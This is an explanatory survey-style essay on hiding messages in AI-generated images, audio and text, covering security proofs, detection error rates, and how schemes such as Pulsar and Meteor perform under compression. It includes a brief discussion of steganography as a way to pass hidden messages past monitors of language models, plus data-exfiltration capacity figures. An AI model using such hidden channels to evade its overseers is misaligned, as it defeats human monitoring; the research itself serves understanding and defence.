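# AI-generated media as cover for covert communication

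## What is covert communication, and why does it need ordinary-looking traffic?

Covert communication is sending a message so that an onlooker does not learn it exists. Researchers usually begin with the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1983. Two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden's agents carry the letters and he reads every one. He allows the letters partly because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery, but he will not allow a letter that looks secret. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) say he would respond to such a letter by putting both prisoners in solitary confinement, which would end the correspondence. The prisoners therefore need to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

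Steganography, the craft of writing such letters, is old. Herodotus tells of a warning about Xerxes that reached the Greeks hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. Modern senders hide messages in pictures, recordings and video. People now make many of these with AI models, so anyone who monitors content or guards data has a practical reason to ask whether a synthetic file hides a message better than a photograph does.

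According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons's prison story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified, the verification of nuclear arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's facilities that would report, for instance, how many missiles were there but not where they were. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly transmit the location along with the number. Simmons found that a message could be hidden in the authentication, the extra bits that let a receiver check that a message is genuine. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that a sender with *r* bits of authentication can use *l* of them for a hidden message without changing the open message, which leaves only *r* − *l* bits to guard against forgery. With 20 bits of authentication and an 8-bit secret, 12 are left.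 Similarly, a message hidden in a picture usually takes the place of details that an honest sender would have left to chance.

### The parties and what they know

A *cover* is an ordinary file with no hidden message. The *payload* is the hidden data, measured in bits or bytes, and a file that carries a payload is a *stego file*. The sender and receiver share a secret *key*, and nobody without it should be able to find or read the payload. The *observer* is whoever inspects the traffic, and plays the warden's role in the story. The observer tries to detect hidden messages with statistical or learned tests, which is called *steganalysis*.

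A passive observer only inspects traffic and raises an alarm if it finds something. An active observer also alters what passes through. Anderson and Petitcolas mention postal censors who deleted the X's from lovers' letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments, in case either carried a hidden meaning. One censor changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The modern equivalent is *sanitisation*, which means altering every passing file slightly to destroy any payload it might carry. An active observer does not have to detect anything, but it must leave the files fit for use, which limits how much it can change them.

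The usual assumption about how much an observer knows comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs set out six rules, the second of which requires that a system need no secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant that of the tables, dictionaries and apparatus, not the key. Too many people in an army have to handle these things, and any one of them may compromise the whole system, even without being corrupt. A key is also easier to change than a whole system. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security depends only on the choice of keys and everything else is treated as public knowledge.

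For synthetic images, the principle means assuming that the observer knows a lot about how the image was generated. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (Levecque, Noirault and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the observer has the image generator, its settings, the procedure for running it backwards, and perhaps the text prompt, but not the key.

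This favors the observer over the sender, which matters when reading experimental results. A hiding scheme that evades such an observer has passed a hard test, but a detector that succeeds with the same knowledge may do much worse in the field. Pevny and Ker (2014) criticized their own field for this in *Universal Batch Steganalysis*. They wrote that most detectors needed to know the exact hiding method and usually the payload size, and also needed training files from the same source as the suspect ones. Someone monitoring a real network may have none of these.

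### Encryption, watermarks and covert channels

Encryption conceals what a message means but not that it exists, and its existence is often the damaging part. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of enciphered traffic between a soldier and a hostile government, from which an observer can draw a conclusion without breaking the cipher. Kerckhoffs gives an older example from seventeenth-century England, where Francis Bacon held it against the Earl of Somerset, on trial for poisoning, that he wrote to his friends in cipher. A sender who hides a message still normally encrypts it first. Good encryption makes the hidden payload look like random bits, so even an observer who guesses where to look finds nothing with an obvious meaning.

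A *watermark* is also a hidden signal in a file, but its purpose is to let a key holder identify the file's origin later. Everyone involved may know that it is there. Anderson and Petitcolas draw the line by asking what counts as a successful attack. Against steganography, the attacker wins by noticing that a file carries something. Noticing a watermark achieves little; the attacker has to make it useless, for example by removing it or by adding so many rival marks that no court can tell which is genuine. A watermark can therefore disturb a file's statistics in ways that would ruin a secret message, provided that people do not see or hear the difference. (*Provenance metadata*, a signed record attached to a file that says how someone made it, is different again, because it hides nothing.)

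*Covert channel* is the loosest of these terms. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) wanted to stop a program from leaking its customer's data to the program's owner. Such leaks were an early form of what security staff now call *exfiltration*, the unauthorised removal of data from an organisation. He sorted them into three classes. Storage channels run through files and other memory that the owner can read later. Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill, in which a program can encode a few extra bits. Lampson's covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a program can make the whole machine run slower or faster, and a second program can measure the change in speed.

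Security engineers later widened the term "covert channel" to include storage channels. Steganography in an image fits neither meaning well. An image is meant to carry information and the sender is allowed to send it, so the closest match in Lampson's list is the doctored bill. An organisation can hardly ban images the way it could close a channel nobody needs. It can still use Lampson's less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

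### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many of today's synthetic images come from *diffusion models*, programs that make a picture by removing noise. To train one, developers add random noise to real pictures in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe this process as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail, which the user can steer by adding a guidance term at each step. In a text-to-image model, the guidance comes from the *prompt*, a written description of the picture.

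The starting noise is a list of random numbers called the *latent vector*. Text-to-image models commonly work in a compressed space and expand the result into a full picture at the end, which keeps the list fairly short. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the older open model that Levecque and colleagues studied, the list has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The program draws each one independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Many different pictures fit a prompt such as "a lighthouse at dusk", and the latent vector determines which one the program produces, including details such as the rocks and clouds.

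Some versions of the procedure add fresh noise along the way, so the same starting latent vector can produce different images. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced a family of samplers that can work without this added noise. The samplers were designed for speed and produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than the earlier method. Without the added noise, the latent vector completely determines the image when the model, prompt and settings are fixed, so one can try to recover the vector from the image.

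*Image Inversion* (2025), a survey, defines *inversion* as mapping a given image back to its latent representation with a trained model. For a diffusion model, this means running the steps in reverse, from the finished picture to the noise, and the result is only an estimate. *FreeInv* (2025) traces the error to the individual steps. Reversing a step exactly would require the network's noise estimate at the next point on the path back, which the program has not reached yet, so it uses the estimate at its current point instead. The mismatch is slight at each step but adds up over the whole path. Compressing the image on its way to the receiver increases the error, so Levecque and colleagues treat the whole round trip, from latent vector to image and back, as a noisy channel.

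Inversion lets a receiver work back from a picture to the numbers behind it. An observer can do the same, but doesn't have the key. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the noise recovered by inversion departed from the expected bell curve even though nobody had hidden anything. An odd-looking latent vector is therefore weak evidence of a hidden message until the observer has compared it with vectors recovered from covers in the same way.

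### Altering a photograph, generating a file

Classical steganography starts with a finished photograph and changes it slightly. The original exists at least for a while, and anyone who obtains both versions can compare them. The changes must also be small enough to pass as camera noise. In *generative steganography*, the sender hides the message while generating a synthetic file, so there is no earlier version to compare. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) treats this independence from an existing cover as the defining feature of the approach. According to Levecque and colleagues, classical hiding alters only the noise in an image, whereas generative hiding alters its content. With the generative method, a different message may therefore produce a different scene.

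The word "cover" is slightly awkward when a model generates the image, since no file exists before the message goes in. Levecque and colleagues keep the term for consistency with two decades of literature, and use it for images that the same model makes from a randomly drawn latent vector. An observer of a synthetic image has to determine whether its latent vector came from chance or from a message, rather than whether someone has tampered with the image, as with a photograph.

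Generated media seems to put the sender in a better position than photographs do, because nobody has an exact statistical description of photographs. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, notes that a sender who knew the exact distribution of covers could match it, then asks whether such knowledge is realistic. It is less far-fetched for the output of a generative model, because the distribution comes from a program that the sender can run. Anderson and Petitcolas imagined something similar in 1998. They wrote that if a perfect compressor for sound or video existed, a sender could feed an encrypted message into the decompressor and get an acceptable recording. They did not offer this as a proof, and a diffusion model is not a perfect decompressor, but the resemblance explains much of the interest in generated media.

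### What counts as detection

A detector gives each file a score and calls the file stego if the score passes a threshold. It can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a cover that the detector calls stego; a *missed detection* is a stego file that it lets through. Suppose an observer tests a detector on 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego files. It flags 100 of the covers and misses 300 of the stego files, so the false-alarm rate is 10%, the missed-detection rate is 30%, and their mean is 20%. A stricter threshold might flag only 20 covers but miss 600 stego files, for a mean of 31%. The *average error* is the lowest mean that any threshold gives:

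average error = minimum over thresholds of (false-alarm rate + missed-detection rate) / 2

This detector's average error is 20% if no other threshold gives a lower one. Guessing gives an average error of 50%, and so does flagging every file, which produces 100% false alarms and no misses. A detector with an average error of 48% or 49% on single files is therefore barely better than guessing.

The average error gives false alarms and missed detections equal weight, which suits a laboratory better than a network. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, an innocent person who posts 500 pictures triggers about 50 alarms. Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025) point out in *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis* that, with very many users and images, false alarms make it harder to find the person who is actually hiding something. Each alarm may also set off an expensive forensic search for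 the method, the key and the message.

### Two kinds of cover traffic

An observer who cannot trust the verdict on one file can look at many. In the contest Ker describes, the sender spreads a payload over a number of files, and the observer combines the weak evidence from all of them into one decision. This is called *pooled steganalysis*. Pevny and Ker extended the approach to look for users who are hiding messages, rather than individual files. Their observer watches a network of many users, most of them innocent, each with many files and slightly different habits and equipment. The method measures how much each user's files, as a group, differ from everyone else's, and ranks the users by how far they deviate from the majority. They tested it on over a million images from real social networks.

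"Cover traffic" can thus mean either a single image that gives no sign of a payload or a flow of files so large and ordinary that one sender in it does not stand out. A sender can have one kind of cover without the other. Someone might send flawless stego files but post 300 landscapes a day to a forum where others post two a week, or behave like every other user but use a hiding method that any competent detector catches. Anderson and Petitcolas thought that the main practical difficulty for police and intelligence agencies lay in the volume of traffic. They called this problem "traffic selection", deciding which calls to intercept out of a huge number, usually in real time.

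Generated media might supply both kinds of cover, the file and the crowd. A synthetic image helps as a file because there is no original to compare it with and its statistics come from a known program. It may also help the sender blend into a crowd, since many people now post such images for innocent reasons, but only in places where synthetic images are common enough to attract no attention. Both advantages have limits. Anderson and Petitcolas observed that the more stego material an observer receives, the better the observer can estimate what honest material looks like, and the less the sender can safely hide in each piece. The observer can also run the same generator to make as many covers for comparison as the budget allows.

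## What do the proofs of undetectability prove?

An observer with a copy of the generator can make thousands of pictures with no hidden message and compare a suspect picture with them. The proofs of undetectability show that there is a limit to how well this comparison, or any other test, can work, including tests nobody has invented yet. The limit depends only on how far the probability distribution of stego files, which carry a hidden message, is from that of covers, which don't.

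### Measuring the difference

The usual measure goes back to 1998, when the cryptographer Christian Cachin presented it at a workshop. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), the extended version, treats the observer's task as a choice between two explanations of the same file. Perhaps an innocent sender produced it, in which case each possible file *c* had some probability P_C(*c*). Or a sender with something to hide produced it, and the probability was P_S(*c*). The relative entropy between the two distributions is

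D(P_C ‖ P_S) = sum over all files *c* of P_C(*c*) × log₂ [ P_C(*c*) / P_S(*c*) ]

The ratio inside the logarithm compares how likely a file is if the sender is innocent with how likely it is if the sender is hiding a message. The sum averages the logarithm of this ratio over everything an innocent sender might send. At 1 bit, a typical cover is about twice as likely if the sender is innocent. Cachin calls a system *ε-secure* if the relative entropy is at most ε, and *perfectly secure* if it is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

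Two rival definitions from the late 1990s were less demanding. One required only that the observer learn nothing about the content of the message, and the other added that the file should change little. Cachin shows with an example why neither is enough. Suppose that covers are long strings of random bits that always contain an even number of ones. A scheme hides one encrypted bit by altering at most two bits of the string, but always leaves an odd number of ones. Nobody without the key can read the message, and the change is a small fraction of the string. Yet an observer who counts the ones catches the sender every time, and the relative entropy is infinite.

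To get from ε to error rates, Cachin uses a standard result: processing a file can never increase the relative entropy. A detector is a kind of processing, since it turns a whole file into a yes or a no. Its answers for covers and for stego files therefore differ by at most ε as well. With α for the false-alarm rate and β for the missed-detection rate, this gives

α × log₂ [ α / (1 − β) ] + (1 − α) × log₂ [ (1 − α) / β ] ≤ ε

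Now take an observer who never accuses an innocent person, perhaps because the law forbids it. Then α is zero, the first term disappears, and what remains is log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, or

β ≥ 2^(−ε)

At ε = 0.01 bits, the observer misses at least 99.3% of stego files. At 0.1 bits the minimum is 93.3%, at 1 bit it is 50%, and at 10 bits it is only 0.1%. The minimum is high for small ε because this observer can flag only files that no innocent sender would produce, and a scheme with a small ε rarely produces such files.

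Most observers will tolerate some false alarms, but this doesn't help them detect many more stego files. At ε = 0.01, an observer who wrongly flags 10% of covers catches at most about 14% of stego files, and no threshold brings the average error below about 47%. These figures are for a single file, and small differences add up when one sender posts many files.

If a platform compresses every picture that users upload, the compression may damage a payload, but the rule about processing means that it cannot make the payload easier to detect.

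### When the observer has limited computing power

Cachin's bound holds even if the observer has unlimited time and computers. Modern cryptography usually settles for less, and Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, did the same for hidden messages. They define security through a game. The observer may first draw as many samples of honest traffic as it likes. It then gets access to a second source, which is either the real hiding system or an impostor that ignores the hidden message and returns honest traffic of the same length. The observer chooses the messages to hide, and also the earlier conversation they follow on from. At the end it guesses which source it had. Its *advantage* is

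advantage = | Pr(it answers "stego" when the source is the hiding system) − Pr(it answers "stego" when the source is honest) |

A scheme is secure up to ε if no observer can gain an advantage above ε within fixed limits on computing time, number of requests and total length of hidden text. This ε is a difference between two probabilities, whereas Cachin's is in bits. A detector at its best threshold has an average error of (1 − advantage) / 2, so an advantage of 4% corresponds to an average error of 48%.

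Letting the observer choose the hidden messages covers a realistic case. A company may suspect an employee of leaking a particular document and have an exact copy of it. If the scheme is secure in this sense, the copy doesn't help the company tell whether the employee's pictures contain the document.

The main advantage of facing an observer with limited computing power is that the sender can use a short key. Against an observer with unlimited computing power, the key has to grow with the message. *A One-time Stegosystem and Applications to Efficient Covert Communication* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2015) brings the ratio of key length to message length close to the best possible, but a long message still needs a long key. Against a limited observer, the sender can stretch a short key with a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that turns a few random bits into a long stream that no feasible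 test can distinguish from coin tosses. Kiayias and colleagues extend their scheme this way.

With short keys the guarantee is conditional, because an observer with unlimited time could try every key. The guarantee also depends on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Hopper and colleagues showed that secure steganography, as they define it, is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. Ordinary encryption with short keys needs them too, so hiding the existence of a message takes no stronger cryptographic assumption than hiding its content, provided that the sender has a perfect supply of covers, which is the harder requirement to meet.

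### Why the difference can be zero

A sender can add information to a file without leaving a trace because generating an innocent file already involves chance, and an encrypted message looks exactly like random data.

A program that draws night landscapes might toss a fair coin to decide whether the moon goes on the left or the right. A sender can encrypt a secret bit with a random key bit shared only with the receiver, then use the result in place of the coin toss. The encrypted bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secret is, so the moon is still on the left in half of the pictures. Even an observer who knows every line of the program cannot distinguish pictures that carry a secret from those that do not, because both kinds have the same distribution. The receiver can use the key to recover the secret bit from the moon's position.

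The match has to be exact. If the program's coin came up "left" 60% of the time, replacing it with a fair bit would make the moon appear on the left too rarely. The relative entropy would be about 0.03 bits per picture, which is small but not zero.

### Couplings, and how much a perfect scheme can carry

Real generators make thousands of choices, few of them as simple as a fair coin toss, so before generative models the proofs covered only special kinds of traffic. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin considered covers whose elements are independent and follow the same distribution. They proved that a perfectly secure scheme can carry a payload that grows in proportion to the length of the cover. In earlier perfectly secure schemes, the payload per element shrank towards zero as the cover grew longer. The result did not apply to ordinary images, because neighboring pixels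 are far from independent.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) dropped the restriction on structure. Its result uses a *coupling*, a way of making two random quantities occur together without changing how either behaves by itself. For example, two fair coins tossed separately give four equally likely combinations. If the coins are glued together, heads to heads, only two combinations are possible, but each coin is still fair. Both arrangements are couplings of two fair coins.

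Their first theorem is that a hiding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling between the encrypted message and the cover. A coupling is secure because an observer without the key sees only the cover, whose distribution a coupling by definition leaves unchanged. The converse is more surprising, because it means that every perfectly secure method, including those nobody has thought of yet, amounts to a coupling.

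Couplings differ greatly in how much they carry. The amount that the stego file reveals to the key holder is the mutual information between the encrypted message X and the cover C:

I(X; C) = H(X) + H(C) − H(X, C)

H stands for entropy, the average unpredictability in bits, and H(X, C) is the entropy of the pair. Two coins tossed separately give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, and two coins glued together give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The separate coins are perfectly secure, but the receiver learns nothing from them. Perfect security fixes H(C), and the encrypted message fixes H(X), so a procedure can carry more information only by lowering H(X, C). This gives the second theorem, that the perfectly secure procedures with the greatest capacity are exactly those that come from a coupling with minimum joint entropy.

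Finding that coupling exactly is strongly NP-hard, according to *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025), so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum. A sender who uses one loses some capacity but no security, because the approximation is still a coupling.

The formula also implies that the payload cannot exceed the entropy of the cover, which is the amount of chance the innocent process would have used anyway. When one outcome is nearly certain, almost nothing can be hidden in it. *Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence about the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous that has reached "Tyrannosaurus". The next word is almost certainly "Rex", and a sender who writes anything else stands out. Hopper and colleagues ruled out such cases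 by requiring that no outcome ever have a probability of one half or more, which Kaptchuk and colleagues consider impractical for real language.

The ceiling is useful to a defender. An organisation that runs the generator itself can estimate the entropy of the output and so limit what a perfectly secure scheme could leak through it, even though it cannot detect the scheme. How close working schemes come to the ceiling has to be measured.

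### What counts as an honest file

The theorems are sound, so any weakness must lie in their assumptions. The most important assumption in proofs for generated media is that the cover distribution consists of honest outputs of the model. Kaptchuk and colleagues say explicitly that their stego files are provably indistinguishable from "honest model output" but not from real communication.

Even with perfect security, an observer who has a good detector for AI-generated images can recognize a stego picture as synthetic as easily as any other picture from the same generator. The detector will not find the message, but where everyone else posts photographs, a synthetic picture may be enough to raise suspicion.

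The comparison also leaves out the sender's habits. If a man who has posted only phone snapshots of his dog for years starts posting AI-generated pictures of lighthouses, his friends will notice, even if each picture comes from exactly the right distribution.

Cachin's definition can account for outside circumstances, such as the news or the local weather, as long as all parties know them. It then compares covers and stego files under the same circumstances. In principle, these could include the sender's job, friends and past posts. But the cover distribution would then have to describe what this person would have sent on this day, and no image generator supplies such a distribution.

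Timing raises a similar problem. Hopper and colleagues define a channel as a series of bits with timestamps, so a sender has to match the timing as strictly as the content. They mention that this might require spreading one block of data over three months. An image generator can produce a picture in seconds, but it doesn't model when an innocent user would have posted it.

The newest definitions describe the sender's computer more carefully but keep the same basic comparison. *STEALTH* (2026), which concerns text, compares the sender's posts with an entire honest conversation, including the point at which each text ends. It uses the rounded probabilities that the sender's software actually computes, because a proof about ideal probabilities may not hold for rounded ones. But the honest conversation still uses the sender's own model, under a public rule for choosing prompts.

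### Exact access to the distribution

To match a distribution exactly, a sender needs some access to it. Hopper and colleagues require less access than later work does, because their sender only needs a source of samples, which could be a program, a camera pointed at a complicated scene, or a person. They call this source "the weakest point of all our constructions", because the proof requires it to be perfect. It has to produce independent samples on demand, and to go back and produce a different continuation of the same history. A person who has to replace an email they just wrote will remember the first one, so the second may not be independent of it. Hopper and colleagues expect a real warden to exploit such flaws.

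The coupling results require the probabilities themselves. *Discop* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts generative models by whether they provide these probabilities. Models that build a text word by word or an image pixel by pixel compute a probability for every option at every step. Others, such as generative adversarial networks (an older kind of image generator), turn random noise into a finished picture without computing its probability.

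A diffusion model that adds no noise during generation resembles the second kind, but its starting point has a known distribution, the bell curve from which the program draws its latent vector. Cachin's rule about processing therefore applies. If the latent vectors of stego files have exactly the right distribution, the finished pictures do too, and any error in the pictures' distribution can be no larger than the error in the vectors' distribution.

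Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concede that exact access is often unrealistic, because even modern models approximate complex distributions imperfectly and what people normally send changes over time and with context. They add that these shifts make it harder for the observer to recognize anything unusual. This is fair, but the sender's guarantee requires an exact match, while the observer can make do with a rough idea of normal traffic and a willingness to investigate.

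These results also assume that the observer only inspects files and doesn't alter them, so they don't guarantee that a hidden message will arrive. In Cachin's model the file reaches the receiver unaltered, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list this assumption among the main limitations of their own work. Hopper and colleagues considered an observer who changes files, but they had to restrict how much it may change. Without that restriction, the observer could replace every message with a new honest sample, which would remove any payload.

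### Secret keys and sound randomness

The sender and receiver need a secret that the observer lacks. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that they exchange it over a secure channel beforehand, so they must have communicated privately at least once. An employee who plans to sell data can arrange that in person, but it is harder for strangers. Backes and Cachin, in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, study a version in which the sender needs only a key that the receiver has published. Kaptchuk and colleagues tried to adapt a classical public-key method to generative models and found the overhead prohibitive, which is why *Meteor* uses a shared secret.

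Reusing a key can make a perfect scheme detectable. In the moon example, suppose the sender uses the same key bits to hide the same message in two series of pictures. The moon will then be on the same side in every matching pair, whereas innocent pairs would agree only half the time. Cachin's definition applies to everything the sender transmits, so the two series together fail it even though each picture alone is indistinguishable from an innocent one.

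The proofs also depend on the quality of the randomness. The security theorem in *Alkaid* (2026) explicitly assumes that nobody can feasibly distinguish the output of the scheme's pseudorandom generator from true randomness. This is a reasonable assumption, and cryptographers have generators that they trust to satisfy it. However, everyday AI software often uses generators that were not designed to keep secrets.

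Several recent schemes use a secret *seed*, the starting number from which a random-number generator computes its whole stream, as the shared key. In *Steganography Without Modification* (June 2026), Mächtle, Sander and colleagues showed that an outsider can often recover the seed from a language model's output, even without the prompt. They conclude that keeping the prompt secret probably does not protect the seed as security proofs require, at least for the sampling setting they tested. In their view, the model should only provide the channel, and the security of the hidden message should not depend on the model at all.

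This result is consistent with the theorems. If an outsider can work back from a generator's output to its seed, that output is distinguishable from true randomness, so a scheme that relies on the generator never met the theorems' condition. But the result undermines any scheme whose designers counted on a hidden prompt as a second line of defense. Mächtle and colleagues reviewed several recent schemes and found only two, *Meteor* among them, that explicitly allow for an observer who knows the prompt. The others left the point implicit or ambiguous. The researchers extend the warning to schemes that use diffusion models, because earlier work, partly their own, had recovered seeds from generated images.

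Their advice amounts to following Kerckhoffs's rule and assuming that the observer also knows the prompt. Kaptchuk and colleagues had already designed *Meteor* to be secure even if the model is public. They add that the best public models outperform anything an individual could train, so a private model would help the sender little.

### Has the old obstacle gone?

For most of the field's history, the unknown cover distribution seemed an impossible obstacle. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) noted that neither side knows the cover source perfectly, and considered it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for complex covers such as digital media. Ding and colleagues explain that sensors and people produced the data through processes too complex to model.

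They believe that generative models have changed this, because the process is now a program whose probabilities are available. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) agree in *SparSamp*, and say openly that researchers now try to match regular AI output instead of natural data. They regard this shift as what makes generative models valuable. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues even suggest that statistical steganalysis may have little value within Cachin's model.

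Changing the goal does not solve the original problem, because the distribution of real photographs is about as unknown as it was in 2009. Researchers can now match the distribution of AI-generated media instead, but this helps the sender only where such media are ordinary traffic. Cachin saw the difficulty from the start. An encrypted string of random bits is perfectly secure by his definition if covers are random bits too, "but no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" For him, the crucial question was how accurately the model describes real data.

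Ding and colleagues do try to show that sending generated data is normal. They cite a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that generative AI would account for 10% of all data produced by 2025, and infer that sharing such data arouses no suspicion. The inference is weak because a worldwide average can differ greatly from what a particular hospital sends out or what one person usually sends another.

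Kaptchuk and colleagues make a more careful case. They leave open how well a model imitates real communication, and argue that a sender can only use the best available approximation because nobody can measure real communication perfectly. They also point out that people already expect to see model output in some settings, such as automated news writing and digital art. In those settings, the guarantee doesn't depend on the model imitating people.

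Others have even less confidence in the formal models. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) acknowledges that generative AI has made the old assumptions more realistic, but argues that there is still no limit on how unreliable a model's predictions may be. The paper deliberately offers no security proof, because doing so would mean "building a palace on the sand".

The optimists seem right about places where AI-generated media is normal, but wrong to generalize from them. On a gallery site for AI art, an innocent picture would come from the same sort of generator as a stego picture, so the proof makes the right comparison. In a family chat full of phone photographs, the theorem is still true but hardly relevant, because the innocent alternative is a photograph. The proof's relevance therefore depends on how often comparable people in the same place send synthetic files,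 and from which models, which has to be measured.

Researchers who want to monitor AI systems raise a different objection. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that the classical definitions depend on a reference distribution of covers and offer no defense once a scheme matches it exactly. Both points are correct. The paper also argues that the definitions assume a sender alters an existing file, which is harder to accept, since Cachin expressly allows the sender to generate the cover. It proposes looking for a hidden signal's effects on behavior rather than for statistical traces in the file. That could work against a perfectly secure scheme, but only if the message has some practical effect and the observer can see it, and a company that inspects outgoing images rarely sees what the recipient does next.

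## Do working schemes for AI-generated images, audio and video keep the guarantee?

A working scheme has to both hide and deliver its messages, and designers have so far managed this only for small payloads. The schemes with the most complete proofs carry a few hundred bytes per picture, and they often lose the message when a website compresses the file. Schemes with larger reported payloads tend to have weaker proofs or no tests against detectors.

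### Pulsar

Researchers often compare new schemes with Pulsar, which Tushar Jois, Gabrielle Beck and Gabriel Kaptchuk published in 2024. It uses diffusion models that generate pixels directly rather than working in a compressed space, as Stable Diffusion does. Its security proof assumes that the observer has limited computing power and that the pseudorandom generator is sound.

*Assemblage* (Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk, 2026), a study of internet censorship co-written by two of Pulsar's designers, measured Pulsar again. It ran the scheme 30 times on each of four models, which generate 256-by-256-pixel images of bedrooms, cats, celebrity faces and places of worship. The average payload ranged from 369 bytes for cats to 618 bytes for places of worship. Payloads also varied widely between images from the same model, with a standard deviation of 262 bytes for cats. Between one and four of each model's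 30 runs produced no usable image.

A few hundred bytes are enough for a password, an encryption key or a short note. Jois and colleagues compressed texts of 300 random English words to about 1,330 bytes each, and typically needed four pictures of places of worship, or 13 of cats, to carry each text. At 618 bytes per picture, a stolen database of one gigabyte would take about 1.6 million pictures.

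Mahfuz, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *PSyDUCK*, tested Pulsar's images with SRNet and SiaStegNet, two neural networks built to detect hidden messages. Neither did better than guessing, as expected from the proof.

The weak point is delivery. Jois and colleagues uploaded Pulsar pictures to eight online platforms and downloaded them from another account. Two returned only compressed copies, and the message was lost on both. Some of the others stored the original file of about 300 kilobytes but often displayed a reduced copy of about 30 kilobytes, from which the receiver could not recover the message. A platform that serves only reduced copies therefore blocks this scheme even if it doesn't try to detect it.

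### Why messages arrive damaged

Pulsar's fragility is typical of schemes built on models that work directly on pixels. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* rebuilt several earlier schemes on the same two models, one pixel-based and one not, so its figures are easier to compare than most. With the pixel-based model, noise, blur or JPEG compression reduced the share of bits recovered correctly to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

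Models with a compressed space, such as Stable Diffusion, held up much better. To recover the latent vector, the receiver first compresses the picture back into that space, which filters out some of the damage. However, this compression does not exactly reverse the expansion that produced the picture, so some bits come out wrong even if nobody alters the file. In the same comparison, a 2024 scheme by Xiaoxiao Hu and colleagues recovered every bit from unaltered pictures with the pixel-based model, but only 97.6% of bits with Stable Diffusion.

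Inversion adds errors of its own. A more careful method can reduce them but takes longer. In one audio scheme, generating a ten-second clip took 6.8 seconds and reading the message took 106 seconds.

The two computers can also get different results from the same calculation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization*, name rounding and lossy processing, such as compression, as the two main causes of failed extraction. Computers store each number to a limited number of digits, and different processors may add the same long list in a different order, which changes how the total is rounded. These small differences can grow over dozens of steps. When Mahfuz and colleagues halved the number of digits available to a model that generates celebrity faces, recovery accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.5% in one configuration and from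 79.6% to 75.6% in another.

Changing the model version does more harm than rounding. The receiver retraces the path from picture to noise with the same network that made the picture, and an updated network defines a different path. In *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes*, Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) require both sides to use the same model, prompt and settings. They note that an adversary who tricked them into downloading different versions could stop the communication but would not learn which pictures carried the messages.

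A few wrong bits may be enough to lose a whole message. In the scheme of Bauer and colleagues, the receiver runs an integrity check and rejects any message that fails it. After JPEG compression at quality 75, a common default, 98.9% of the bits were still correct, but only 40% of the messages arrived whole. Cropping the picture from 512 to 509 pixels on each side, a change no viewer would notice, left 98.1% of the bits correct but only 3.4% of the messages whole.

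### Images that survive compression

Bauer and colleagues' scheme comes closest to combining a full proof with real-world delivery. It hides 2,087 bits, about 261 bytes, in a 512×512-pixel Stable Diffusion image. When the images were saved as PNG files, which keep every pixel, 91.5% of the messages arrived intact. At JPEG quality 75, the rate was 36% in one test and 40% in another, and at quality 50 it was 17%. Half of the messages survived when the images were shrunk to half their width and height.

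A larger payload was possible, but it would not have arrived intact. Without any redundancy, a picture had room for about 12,500 bits, but every message had errors. At about 780 bits, every message came through intact. *ASIR*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a "persistent capacity–robustness trade-off" in this kind of scheme and attributes it to the message weakening as the model turns noise into a picture.

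Li and colleagues report a much larger figure, 16,384 bits or 2,048 bytes in a picture of the same size. They count correct bits instead of whole messages. Their receiver got 98.5% of the bits right from PNG files, 92.7% at JPEG quality 70 and 88.2% at quality 50. Even the PNG figure means about 240 wrong bits per picture, so a usable version would have to spend part of the payload on error correction. If errors strike bits independently at a rate *e*, information theory limits the usable share of the payload to

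usable share = 1 − H(*e*), where H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

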